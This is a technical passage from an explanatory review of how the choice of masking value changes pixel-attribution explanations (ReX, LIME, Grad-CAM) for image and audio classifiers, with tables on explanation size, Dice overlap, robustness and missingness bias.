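Chanchal and colleagues measured how much the masking value matters for ordinary photographs by running the same searches with all four usual constants on three standard networks. Neither the flood maps, which come from one network, nor the three-pixel classifier, which is far simpler than any network in use, can show this. The researchers posted their results in October 2025 and later revised them, adding two explanation tools and dropping one dataset. The figures below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

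### The comparison

The networks are ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2. All three are convolutional, meaning that they process an image mainly by sliding small filters across it. For each network, Chanchal and colleagues took 150 photographs from each of three collections:

- ImageNet-1k, the standard set with 1,000 classes
- ImageNet-v2, a later set that other researchers gathered to match it
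- PASCAL-VOC, which has 20 broad classes such as "bus", "cat" and "person"

They ranked the pixels with ReX, LIME or Grad-CAM and extracted explanations at confidence thresholds γ of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

The paper mainly introduces a method that needs no masking value, and compares it with the four constants. Chanchal and colleagues therefore had a reason to choose tests on which constants do badly, but little reason to favour one constant over another. This makes the differences among the four constants more trustworthy than the differences between the constants and their own method.

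### Size

With ReX and a threshold of 0.9, the explanations covered these average percentages of the image:

| Dataset | Network | Minimum | Maximum | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-50 | 20.27 | 21.84 | 10.97 | 13.04 |
| ImageNet-1k | RegNetY | 10.16 | 9.68 | 6.29 | 6.70 |
| ImageNet-1k | EfficientNet-V2 | 18.29 | 18.54 | 17.40 | 17.35 |
| ImageNet-v2 | ResNet-50 | 22.09 | 22.64 | 11.23 | 13.54 |
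| ImageNet-v2 | RegNetY | 10.79 | 10.86 | 7.03 | 7.53 |
| ImageNet-v2 | EfficientNet-V2 | 16.98 | 15.09 | 16.35 | 15.99 |
| PASCAL-VOC | ResNet-50 | 13.26 | 5.92 | 4.60 | 4.53 |
| PASCAL-VOC | RegNetY | 3.07 | 3.35 | 2.86 | 2.52 |
| PASCAL-VOC | EfficientNet-V2 | 7.35 | 5.74 | 6.71 | 5.81 |

On ResNet-50, masking with the maximum gave explanations about twice as large as masking with zero on both versions of ImageNet, or roughly 11,000 pixels instead of 5,500 in a 224 by 224 image. The confidence threshold γ has an effect of similar size, so reporting the masking value is as important as reporting the threshold. On ImageNet-1k, explanations made with the maximum and a γ of only 0.3 covered an average of 10.56% of the image, close to the result for zero with a γ of 0.9.

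The effect was smaller on RegNetY. On EfficientNet-V2 it almost vanished, with all four ImageNet-1k averages within 1.2 percentage points of each other.

An average over 150 photographs is not very precise, because explanation size varies a lot between photographs. When Chockler and colleagues ran ReX with ResNet50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation was slightly larger than the average (3.5% of the image against 3.3%). If that also holds here, each average in the table has a standard error of about 8% of its value. That is far too small to explain the doubling on ResNet-50, but it could explain the differences on EfficientNet-V2 and the gap between zero and the mean on RegNetY. The uncertainty in the differences is probably lower than this suggests, because all four constants were tested on the same photographs.

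Chance in ReX's random cuts could also produce differences between masking values, but Grad-CAM can rule this out as the main cause. It ranks pixels without random cuts or a masking value, so their order stays the same and any difference in size comes from the extraction step. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet-1k, changing the masking value from zero to the maximum nearly doubled the number of pixels the network needed, from 27.54% to 51.41% of the image.

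Dividing the largest of the four averages by the smallest gives a rough measure of each tool's sensitivity to the constant. For ImageNet-1k at a γ of 0.9, the ratios are:

| Network | Grad-CAM | ReX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| RegNetY | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

LIME is the most sensitive to the masking value on every network. It is unsurprisingly more sensitive than Grad-CAM, which doesn't use the masking value to rank pixels. LIME and ReX both do, but LIME may be more sensitive because the two tools rank pixels using different images. LIME usually masks about half of the segments at random, whereas the extraction step tests images that are mostly masked. ReX concentrates on small unmasked regions, so its ranking comes from images more like those in the extraction step.

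### Why zero resembles the mean, and why networks differ

Zero and the mean gave explanations of similar size, never more than 2.4 percentage points apart in the table. If zero is the ImageNet grey, as seems likely, both are mid-greys for most photographs. Normalised ImageNet pixels have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1. By the formula in the previous section, masking a typical photograph with either grey therefore changes its pixels by an average squared amount of about 1, compared with about 5 for black and 7 for white. More pixels should have to be restored to overcome a larger change, and on ResNet-50 with ImageNet the maximum did give the largest explanations, followed by the minimum.

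The size of the disturbance can't be the whole reason, though. The mean changes a photograph less than any other constant, yet on ImageNet-1k, masking with zero gave smaller ReX explanations than masking with the mean at every threshold on both ResNet-50 and RegNetY. This may be because convolutional networks usually pad the borders of their input with zeros, so a block of zeros resembles the padding around every training image.

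Training may also explain why the networks differ. Some training recipes blank out random rectangles in the photographs, which gets a network used to flat patches. Two networks with the same architecture could therefore react differently to the same mask if only one was trained this way.

ResNet-50 behaved differently on PASCAL-VOC. The minimum gave by far the largest explanations there, while the maximum gave explanations fairly close in size to those for zero and the mean. Grad-CAM explanations showed the same pattern, at 19.01% for the minimum and between 9% and 10.2% for the other three values, so the ReX search did not cause it. With the threshold at 0, the ReX explanations covered 8.54% of the image for the minimum and 1.60% for zero.

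The networks' accuracy on PASCAL-VOC, 83 to 85%, suggests that they had been retrained to output its 20 classes. If so, the weights changed as well as the photographs. A retrained network that associates a large dark area with one class would need many restored pixels before it predicted a different class. In any case, the architecture alone doesn't determine which constant gives the largest explanations.

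### Position

Two explanations can be the same size and still consist of different pixels. Chanchal and colleagues measured the overlap with the Dice score, the measure that Schlegel and Hänsch used to compare predicted water with its labels. For two sets of pixels A and B, it is

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A ∩ B| is the number of pixels in both sets. Suppose that one explanation has 100 pixels, another has 300, and they share 80. The score is 2 × 80 / 400 = 0.4. Even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, the score would be only 0.5, because the measure also penalises a difference in size. For two sets of equal size, the score is simply the fraction of each that also belongs to the other.

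The next table gives the agreement among the four constants, averaged over all pairs of constants and all six thresholds. Each range covers the three networks.

| Tool | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-v2 | PASCAL-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.50–0.65 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.31–0.39 |
| LIME | 0.63–0.75 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72–0.82 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.61–0.74 |

The figures here come from the paper's detailed results. The paper's text gives a narrower and higher range, 0.56 to 0.78. That is close to the three tools' averages on ImageNet-1k (0.57, 0.67 and 0.78), so it probably leaves out PASCAL-VOC, where agreement was lowest.

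Grad-CAM's explanations of a single photograph under different masking constants are nested, so a score below 1 reflects only their difference in size. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, Grad-CAM scored 0.72 and ReX scored 0.50. The lower ReX score suggests that the constant affects the position of ReX's explanations as well as their size.

EfficientNet-V2, the network that classified the ibex, shows this more clearly. On ImageNet-1k, its ReX explanations had almost the same average size under all four constants, but their overlap was only 0.65, so roughly a third of a typical explanation changed with the constant. Average size alone therefore does not show how much the masking value affects this network's explanations.

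The low agreement on PASCAL-VOC is partly due to the smaller explanations, because the same shift reduces the overlap between small regions by a larger fraction. Two squares of 40 by 40 pixels offset horizontally by 5 pixels share 87.5% of their area, but two squares of 10 by 10 pixels with the same offset share only half.

A score of 0.50 is hard to judge without a comparison. Two random sets that each cover 15% of the image would score about 0.15, so the explanations agree far more than they would by chance. The best comparison would be two ReX runs with the same constant and different random cuts, but the overlap results include no such pair, so some of the disagreement could come from the search.

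Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, kept the masking value fixed and changed the network instead. They took the most accurate network from each of five architectures and compared the ReX explanations for photographs that all five classified correctly. The average Dice scores were between 0.14 and 0.30. The two experiments used different photographs and thresholds, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but changing the network appears to alter an explanation considerably more than changing the masking value does.

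### Robustness on other backgrounds

An explanation is sufficient on the background that the search used, but it may fail on any other. To measure this, Chanchal and colleagues pasted the explanation's pixels onto a set K of new backgrounds and counted how often the network still gave the original class. This share is the robustness β:

β = (number of backgrounds k in K with N(x(S, k)) = N(x)) / |K|

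Here x(S, k) is background k with the photograph's pixels in S pasted over it. An explanation that works on 62 of 100 backgrounds has a β of 0.62.

One test pasted the explanation onto 100 randomly chosen solid colours. Each resulting image is the same as if everything outside the explanation had been masked with that colour. The test therefore repeats the sufficiency condition with 100 other masking values, so β directly measures how much the explanation depends on the masking value used to produce it.

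The three-pixel classifier shows what can happen. Its score for the kept set {1} on a grey background b is 1.8 − 2b, which exceeds the cutoff of 1.7 only if b is below 0.05. If the backgrounds are spread evenly from black to white, β is 0.05. The same calculation for the other explanations gives:

| Masking value in the search | Explanation | Backgrounds that keep class A | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | {1} | below 0.05 | 0.05 |
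| Minimum | {1, 2} | below 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Mean | {1, 3} | above 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Maximum | {3} | above 0.525 | 0.475 |

All four are valid minimal explanations for their own masking value, but their robustness ranges from almost zero to 0.85. The mean gives the most robust explanation here only because of the particular weights and pixels in the example.

In the real networks, no constant was consistently the most robust for a given network or dataset. An earlier version of the paper also included Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. With RegNetY, the minimum and maximum gave similar robustness on both ImageNet sets, while the mean seemed the best choice on Caltech-256. A constant chosen from the results on one dataset could therefore be a poor choice for another. The method without a masking value was more robust than the constants in most cases.

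A harder test pasted the explanations' pixels onto 100 photographs of a different class from the same dataset. Robustness was much lower for every fill. Even for Chanchal and colleagues' own method, it was only about 20% at a γ of 0.9. They attribute the drop to the network's existing confidence in the background. On a solid colour, the network's confidence is spread almost evenly over the classes, so a few pixels can change the top class. On a photograph of a dog, the network already strongly favours one class, and the pasted pixels have to overcome that. Low robustness on photographs is therefore partly due to competing evidence and doesn't imply that the explanation's pixels were irrelevant.

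Robustness also can't be the only measure of quality. The complete photograph covers every background, so it always has a β of 1, although it explains nothing. More generally, a larger explanation leaves less of the background visible. On ResNet-50, explanations made with the maximum masking value were twice the size of those made with zero, so a fair comparison of their robustness would first have to match them for size.

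One could instead require robustness from the start. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, replace the masking value with a masking function, which can give each pixel a different value or insert another photograph. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the predicted class under every fill in a chosen collection, which amounts to a β of 1 on that collection. The user must still choose the fills. In their experiments, the masking function is a constant 0.

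### Redundant pixels and transfer between networks

An explanation has redundant pixels if masking some of its pixels would not change the predicted class. If 400 of its 500 pixels are enough on their own to produce that class, a fifth of the explanation is redundant.

Redundancy also depends on the masking value. In the three-pixel classifier, pixel 2 is redundant in {1, 2} when the mask is black, because {1} is enough, but necessary when the mask is the image minimum of 0.1. Removing redundant pixels makes an explanation smaller, but can also make it less robust to a change in masking value.

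An explanation can also fail when the background contains more pixels from the original photograph. Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that ResNet50 classified as a ladybird. When they restored a few more pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number), the model classified the image as a young newt. It classified the complete photograph as a ladybird.

Transfer is the share of explanations found with one network that another network assigns to the same class. High transfer suggests that the pixels carry information about the class and do not merely trigger a quirk of one network. However, two networks with similar training might respond to the mask in the same way, so high transfer is stronger evidence when the background also changes.

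Chanchal and colleagues included a transfer test and plotted its results without tabulating them. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me (2026)* gives more detail for sound, testing whether parts of a recording that are sufficient for one model are also sufficient for others. It compared five models that recognise emotion in voices. One model's sufficient parts were generally not sufficient for the other four, and only one other model's sufficient parts were sufficient for it. Larger parts that were both sufficient and necessary transferred slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. An explanation that fails to transfer may still be accurate about its own model, because models can rely on different parts of the same input.

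### Does smaller mean better?

Chockler and colleagues treat size as a robust measure of an explanation's quality. They reason that an explanation should be a minimal set of pixels, so any others in it are extraneous. If a tool ranks the important pixels first, extraction stops early and the explanation is small. In their tests with ResNet50 on ImageNet, the average explanation covered 3.3% of the image for ReX, 4.9% for Grad-CAM and 6.5% for LIME.

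When the photograph, network, masking value and threshold are all the same, a smaller set of pixels means that the ranking was better suited to the test. But that can be because the ranking fits the masking value. ReX ranks pixels with the same kind of masked image that it later uses for extraction, which gives it an advantage over Grad-CAM that may not carry over to another masking value.

The choice of masking value can reverse the ranking of tools by explanation size, where smaller is better. On RegNetY with ImageNet-1k and a γ of 0.9, LIME's explanations averaged 7.21% of the image when the masking value was zero, compared with 10.49% for Grad-CAM. With the maximum as the masking value, LIME's averaged 25.12% and Grad-CAM's 13.02%. ReX had the smallest explanations in both cases.

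Size is even less reliable for choosing between masking values. A fill that supports the class reduces the number of pixels needed, which is the opposite of what a neutral fill should do. In the extreme case, the explanation is empty and reveals nothing about the photograph. In the three-pixel classifier, zero gives a single-pixel explanation with a β of 0.05, while the most robust explanation has two pixels. The sizes alone don't show whether zero gave small explanations on ResNet-50 because grey disturbs the network least or because it supports some of the classes.

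Small explanations can also be hard for people to interpret. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked, even though people could find no meaningful features in the remaining pixels. If a network really works this way, a tiny, unintelligible explanation describes it accurately, but the small size doesn't make the explanation more useful to a reader.

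ReX's advantage in size also shrinks under a stricter requirement. Kelly and Chockler looked for sets of pixels that are sufficient for the classification, change the class when removed, and reproduce the network's original confidence to four decimal places. On average, ReX needed about 53% of the image for this, LIME 54% and Grad-CAM 59%. For sufficiency alone, ReX needed about 4% and LIME 14%.

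Kelly and Chockler also co-wrote the comparison of the four constants. In its earlier version, they took nearly the opposite view of size and suggested that the larger and more robust explanations from their new method were likely to increase trust, though they had not tested this on users.

### Comparing networks by the size of their explanations

Kelly and colleagues used size to study the networks themselves. They ran ReX on fifteen networks, three from each of five architectures, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The masking value was always 0, applied after preprocessing, so its colour may have differed between networks. The average explanation covered:

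- 5 to 8% of the image for ConvNeXt and EVA, which include the largest networks
- 10 to 16% for ViT
- 13 to 14% for ResNet-152
- 23 to 25% for Inception

Kelly and colleagues conclude that large networks tend to be "myopic", using very little of the image. They suggest that this may indicate overfitting and that it raises safety concerns in areas such as healthcare and autonomous navigation.

They also offer another interpretation, in which explanation size reflects how well a network classifies masked images. Inception would then need more pixels because the mask disrupts its classification more. A small explanation is a strength under this interpretation but a weakness under the other, and an experiment with a single masking value can't show which is correct. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that networks may be sensitive to different baselines.

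The later comparison of the four constants supports this. On ImageNet-1k at a γ of 0.9, ResNet-50 had smaller explanations than EfficientNet-V2 with zero (10.97% against 17.40%) and with the mean, but larger ones with the minimum and maximum. Which of the two is more "myopic" therefore depends on the colour of the mask. The order reversed only at the higher thresholds. At a γ of 0, the plain definition that Kelly and colleagues used, ResNet-50 had the smaller explanations with all four constants. RegNetY had the smallest explanations of the three networks at every threshold and with every constant, so some differences between networks persist when the mask changes.

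Kelly and colleagues also found that explanations were larger when the network had misclassified the photograph, by 2.6 percentage points on average. They propose treating an unusually large explanation as a sign that the classification may be wrong. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than the effect of changing the masking value. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1k, changing the value from zero to the maximum added 4.1 points at a γ of 0 and 10.9 at a γ of 0.9. Anyone using this check would have to calibrate it separately for each masking value.

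The fifteen networks included transformers (ViT and EVA), which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. The comparison of the four constants covered only convolutional networks, so it does not show whether the transformers' explanations would stay the same size with a different masking value.

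## When the masked area itself counts as evidence for a class

In the radar images of floods, masking dry land with a dark value gave the network false evidence of water. This is an example of missingness bias, a systematic shift of predictions towards certain classes caused by the masking itself. The bias can occur even when the fill doesn't look like anything to a person, as long as masking part of the input consistently shifts the network's predictions towards the same few classes.

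Missingness bias is nearly the opposite of blindness to matching pixels, and one black mask can cause both in the same brain scan. Covering the scan's black border changes nothing, because the mask matches the pixels it replaces. But if the mask covers grey tissue far from a tumour, missingness bias can turn the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", even though the mask removed nothing relevant.

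Missingness bias also differs from general unreliability on out-of-distribution inputs, where a network might misclassify many masked images but scatter its errors over all the classes. Tools like LIME fit their scores to many masked versions of the image, so scattered errors partly cancel out, but errors that all lean towards one class don't.

### Measuring the shift

The usual measure compares how often the network outputs each class on clean images and on masked ones. Let qₖ be the share of clean images that get class k, and pₖ the share of masked images that do. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, define the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

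D = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

D is 0 if the shares are identical, and it grows as they move apart.

Suppose a network labels 50 of 100 clean scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy". If masking changes 20 "tumour" predictions to "healthy" and 20 "healthy" predictions to "tumour", the shares are still 50/50 and D is 0, although 40 predictions changed. If masking instead changes 30 "tumour" predictions to "healthy" and nothing else, the shares become 20/80 and D is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. D is higher even though fewer predictions changed, because all the changes were in the same direction.

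D can also be above 0 for a legitimate reason. If the mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, but it still counts as bias under this measure. A fair test therefore has to leave the decisive part of the image visible, or at least check whether the shift persists when that part is visible.

### Black squares and crossword puzzles

The term "missingness bias" comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022). They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, divided each into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and blacked out more and more of them. With half of the squares black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph with scattered black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, and Jain and colleagues conclude that the network was classifying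 the pattern of the mask.

Predictions also changed quickly when the least salient squares, which are mostly background, were blacked out first, so losing important content doesn't explain the result. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the old ones.

Jain and colleagues tracked the skew with entropy, which is highest when predictions are spread evenly over the classes. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, as they nearly are for ImageNet, D equals the fall in entropy from clean to masked predictions, which is ln 1000 minus the entropy of the masked predictions.

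Replacing black with the dataset mean, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel changed the results little. Blurring the squares reduced the bias, but a blur leaves information behind, and the researchers could still roughly tell the class of a completely blurred photograph. The shape of the mask therefore seems to matter as well as its colour. The effect was weaker for very large squares, so it may be weaker in ReX, which starts with large rectangles. ReX may still favour some other class, since a mostly grey image with one small patch of photograph is also unnatural.

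The vision transformer ViT-S did much better. It often kept its prediction with large parts of the image missing, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. But the researchers also masked the two models' inputs differently, leaving the masked patches out of the transformer's input instead of painting them black. With the patches painted black, the transformer was more biased than with them left out but still less biased than ResNet-50, so both the architecture and the masking method contribute to the difference.

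ResNet-50's predictions became much more stable under masking after Jain and colleagues retrained it on photographs with half of the squares blacked out.

### What the bias did to LIME

Jain and colleagues then ran LIME on ResNet-50 with the eight masking colours, including black and white, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the squares that LIME ranked highest. The rankings agreed little more than random ones would.

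This result is much worse than the one Chanchal and colleagues obtained with LIME on the same architecture. For ImageNet-1k, they report an average Jaccard score of 0.52 between explanations from different masking values, meaning that two explanations shared about half the pixels that appeared in either. Their four constants were less extreme: they included no saturated reds or greens, and two were probably similar greys. They also compared explanations that had passed a sufficiency test, whereas Jain and colleagues compared fixed numbers of top-ranked squares. The networks' training may also have differed.

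A further experiment tested whether the LIME explanations were right. It masked the top-ranked squares and counted how many predictions changed, on the assumption that a better explanation changes them sooner. The researchers tried four rankings on ResNet-50:

- LIME's ranking for that network
- LIME's ranking for a second ResNet-50 from a separate training run
- LIME's ranking for the transformer
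- a random ranking

Masking by any of the four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate. This is stronger evidence against the test than against LIME, because if masking almost any squares changes the prediction, the test can't separate good rankings from bad ones. After the network was retrained on masked photographs, its own LIME ranking did better than the other three.

### Scans that turn "healthy"

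A skew towards "crossword puzzle" is easy to notice, but in medicine the favoured class can be a plausible diagnosis. Sridhar and colleagues give the example of a vision transformer that correctly labels a brain scan "tumour", and still does so when only some of the relevant area is visible. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan instead, it outputs "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

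The same drift appeared across the dataset. It persisted when the researchers left the central patches unmasked, where the tumour is most likely to be, so hiding the tumour can't explain all of it. The example also shows that a transformer can have a strong missingness bias if the masking paints over pixels.

Earlier remedies retrain the network, change its architecture or look for a better fill. Sridhar and colleagues leave both the network and the fill alone and correct the output. Their method, MCal, takes the network's raw scores z, one per class, and replaces them with

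Wz + c

where W is a square matrix and c is a list of constants, one per class. To fit W and c, they run the network on pairs of clean and masked inputs and adjust the numbers until the corrected scores for the masked input match the class of the clean one as closely as possible. This fitting problem is convex, so it has no inferior local optimum in which the procedure could get stuck. With four classes, W and c contain only 20 numbers, and the fitting runs took five seconds or less. Because the bias changes with the amount of masking, the researchers recommend a separate correction for each masked fraction, and they used sixteen for images, from 0/16 to 15/16.

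They tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue), two of exam questions and three of tables. On one of the image datasets, D was:

- 0.170 with black patches and no correction
- 0.150 when the transformer's attention skipped the masked patches
- 0.097 with the dataset's mean colour as the fill
- 0.009 with MCal

For two equally common classes, a D of 0.170 would mean a shift from 50/50 to about 78/22, and a D of 0.009 would mean a shift to about 57/43. Retraining the network on masked images did better than MCal on the brain scans, lowering D to 0.0007. A single correction for all masked fractions usually did worse than retraining.

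Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the output, which contradicts the common view that fixing it takes a lot of computation. Their results support this for their datasets, but a low D doesn't show that the predictions are correct, since a network that assigned classes at random in the right proportions would have a D of 0. Accuracy on masked inputs also rose at every masked fraction in the experiments they plot, which is more reassuring.

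MCal's target is the clean image's class, even when the mask covers the evidence for it. If a scan's tumour is hidden, the target is still "tumour". A correction that learns this too well could bias the network towards the clean image's class, so that it outputs "tumour" for a scan with no tumour visible. A minimal explanation could then leave the tumour out.

MCal doesn't need the network's weights, but unlike ReX, it does need the raw score of every class, which some commercial services don't provide. Networks with many classes are also harder to correct. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, W and c would contain about a million numbers, which could easily overfit a small set of examples. The researchers suggest keeping only the diagonal of W in such cases, which would leave 2,000 numbers.

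### What a fully masked recording sounds like

If a fill carried no information, a network should have no particular response to an input made up entirely of that fill. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this for sound in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, using 1,100 clips and three networks that recognise 527 classes of sound from a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. Masking a spectrogram works much like masking a photograph.

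They compared three fills: zero, the clip's average level at each frequency, and random noise scaled to those levels. The networks were AST, a transformer, and two versions of a convolutional network called PANNs. Training for AST and one PANNs version included setting random bands of the spectrogram to zero. The table gives the most common top class for fully masked clips, with its average confidence. Each class has its own confidence between 0 and 1, so the confidences need not add up to 1.

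| Fill | AST | PANNs, no blanking in training | PANNs, blanking in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Silence, 0.61 | Silence, 0.33 | Music, 0.19 |
| Average level | Mains hum, 0.69 | Buzzer, 0.22 | Sine wave, 0.51 |
| Noise | White noise, 0.47 | White noise, 0.34 | Static, 0.23 |

Most of these answers are right. A spectrogram of zeros represents silence, and a constant level at each frequency sounds like a hum. The networks were working properly, and every fill was a sound they had learned to recognise. ImageNet, by contrast, has no class for a blank picture.

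García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that no fill is free of information. Their formal standard for such a fill is very strict, requiring a confidence of exactly 0.5 for all 527 classes. Arguably, a network that detects nothing should instead give every class a low confidence. The table supports their conclusion better than the formal standard does, because it shows that the favoured class changes with the fill.

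### Output shifts along and across an axis

The same study examined about 95 million partly masked clips. The researchers treat each clip's scores for the 527 classes as a point in 527-dimensional space. The axis is the line between the point for the fully masked clip and the point for the original. If restoring parts of a clip only brought back the original output gradually, the point would move along this line. Any distance from the line is a change in the output other than a shift between the fully masked and original outputs.

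Let d be the step from the fully masked output to the original one, and Δ the step from the fully masked output to that of a partly masked clip. Then

τ = (Δ · d) / |d|²

is how far along the axis the output has moved, from 0 for fully masked to 1 for the original, and |Δ − τd| is its distance from the axis.

Suppose there are only two classes, "dog" and "hum", and the scores are (0, 0) for the fully masked clip, (4, 0) for the original and (2, 1.5) for a half-masked version. The half-masked output is halfway along the axis, so τ is 0.5, but it is 1.5 away from the axis because the "hum" score has risen. The whole step is 2.5 long, so the off-axis share is 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

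In the experiments, this share averaged 41–53% for AST and 67–77% for the two versions of PANNs. This share and the on-axis share don't add up to 100%, because the two distances are the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the whole step. In the example they are 60% and 80% of the step. Even when this share is 77%, the on-axis movement is about 64% of the step.

Not all of the off-axis movement comes from the fill. If a clip contains a dog and then a voice, masking the dog should raise "speech" relative to "dog", which can also move the output off the axis. The main off-axis direction often depended on the network and fill but barely on how much was masked, which is better evidence that the fill has an effect. For PANNs trained without blanking, under the zero fill, the main directions at different masked fractions had an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1. But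 for the version trained with blanking, under noise, the similarity fell as low as 0.02 for some pairs of fractions.

Training with blanked-out bands roughly halved the variation in off-axis distance under the zero fill but hardly changed it under the other two fills. A network apparently adapts to the particular fill used in training.

LIME models only the score of the class it is explaining, so it can't detect changes in the scores of other classes. In the example, it would show that "dog" is halfway back but not that "hum" has risen. In ReX, a rise in a rival class's score can make a set of pixels fail the sufficiency test even while the original class's score is rising.

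### Flat outputs or confident ones?

For images, two studies appear to disagree about fully masked inputs. Chanchal and colleagues found near-flat outputs on solid colours, while *Back to the Baseline* reports that a network confidently predicted classes for most of the fills tested. Its appendix on the experiment, however, says "some" rather than "most".

*Back to the Baseline* used a different network, ResNet50V2, which has a modified version of ResNet-50's design and its own weights.

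The fills also differed, which may be enough to explain the conflict. *Back to the Baseline* classified eight of its eleven fills. Five of the eleven are solid colours (zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean, its median and the image's mean), and the other six are noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. Between three and six of the eight were therefore textured, and the confident predictions could all have come from those.

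"Flat" and "confident" may also describe similar outputs. Suppose one of 1,000 classes has a confidence of 0.05 and the other 999 share the rest equally. The entropy is then about 98% of its maximum, so the output is almost flat, yet the top class has fifty times its confidence under an even split. Chanchal and colleagues give no figures for flatness. Averaging the outputs across colours would hide even more, because a network could respond strongly to each of 100 colours but with a different class each time.

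There is independent evidence that flat outputs are common. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that, across eight datasets, outputs tended to drift towards the prediction a network would make if it had to ignore its input as inputs became less like the training data. For a classifier, that prediction is the share of each class in the training data. In the networks examined, unusual inputs produced weaker internal signals, so the output depended mostly on constants in the network. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so the drift there is towards a flat output.

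Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to this drift, such as images altered to fool the network, and they don't claim to know exactly when it occurs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats the drift as one of two regimes. In the other, the network extends its last learned trend and its output diverges, although a classifier's confidences can't exceed 1. A solid colour is a good candidate for the first, flat regime because it has no edges or texture to produce strong signals. It is less clear that noise belongs in the second, because Kang and colleagues saw the drift when they added noise to small photographs.

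A network that falls back to its training data's class shares on masked images can appear to have missingness bias. Suppose 60% of the training scans are healthy and the network gives "healthy" a 60% probability on every masked scan. Its confidences are sensible, but the top class is always "healthy". If the network labels 60% of clean scans "healthy", D is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. D uses only the top class, so it can't distinguish this network from one that treats black pixels as evidence of health.

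Running all four networks on the same solid colours and textured fills would settle the disagreement, provided the results include the top confidence and entropy for each image and the colour each network received. Flat outputs on blank images would still not rule out bias on partly masked ones, because a completely black picture has no grid of squares and can't resemble a crossword.

### How the bias changes minimal explanations

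The masking value can make it easier or harder for the original class to beat its rivals, which changes the size of the explanation. Suppose each restored patch adds 1 to the original class's lead over its strongest rival. If the rival is ahead by 3 on the fully masked image, the explanation needs four patches. It needs only two if a different masking value puts the rival ahead by 1, and seven if the rival is ahead by 6.

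The same masking value can therefore shrink the explanations for one class and enlarge those for another. If the masked area counts as evidence for "healthy", a search would find tiny explanations for healthy scans and large ones for tumours. A reader might conclude that the network classifies patients as healthy on very little evidence, when most of the evidence came from the mask. The average explanation size over both classes could still look normal.

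With many classes, enlargement should be far more common. A fill that favours one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes helps only the photographs of that class, and a random sample of 150 photographs will probably contain none, so in nearly all of the sample the favoured class competes with the class being explained. With the 20 classes of PASCAL-VOC, seven or eight photographs in 150 would benefit if the classes were equally common. This would fit the unusually large explanations that Chanchal and colleagues found for ResNet-50 on PASCAL-VOC with the minimum as the masking value. Checking this would involve finding the class that the network gives to an image filled with the minimum, then comparing explanation sizes for that class and the others.

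The masked area can also change where an explanation is located in the image. If the mask's pattern, such as a crossword-like grid, is the main evidence for a rival class, restoring pixels that break up the pattern may help the original class more than restoring part of the object. The search would then return those pixels, so the explanation could consist of background even though the network normally relies on the object.

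A user can detect the extreme case, in which the fill alone produces the original class, with one extra query on the fully masked image. A fill that only contributes to the classification is harder to notice, because the explanation still contains pixels and still passes the sufficiency test. The robustness test on solid colours can reveal this problem, since a set of pixels that was sufficient only because of the fill should fail on many of the colours.

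## Learned masking values and fills taken from images

A fill can fail by leaving some of the original content in place, as mean grey does in a foggy image, or by giving the network something unfamiliar to react to, as a grid of black squares does. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues require a fill to avoid both problems by removing the information in the masked area and keeping the masked image close to the network's training data. It is hard to do both with a constant value, so researchers have turned to fills taken from images and to masking values learned from the network.

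### Measuring the two demands

To measure how well a fill removes content, Picard and colleagues use the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them into confidences. Recognisable content pushes the logits away from zero, so their overall size should fall as an effective fill covers more of the photograph.

For the second demand, they use the network's features, the numbers that its penultimate layer passes to the last one. They compute the features of the masked image, find the training image with the most similar features, and measure the distance between the two sets of features. A large distance means the masked image is out of distribution for this network, whether or not it looks strange to a person.

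Of the eleven fills tested, those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data, and none did well on both measures.

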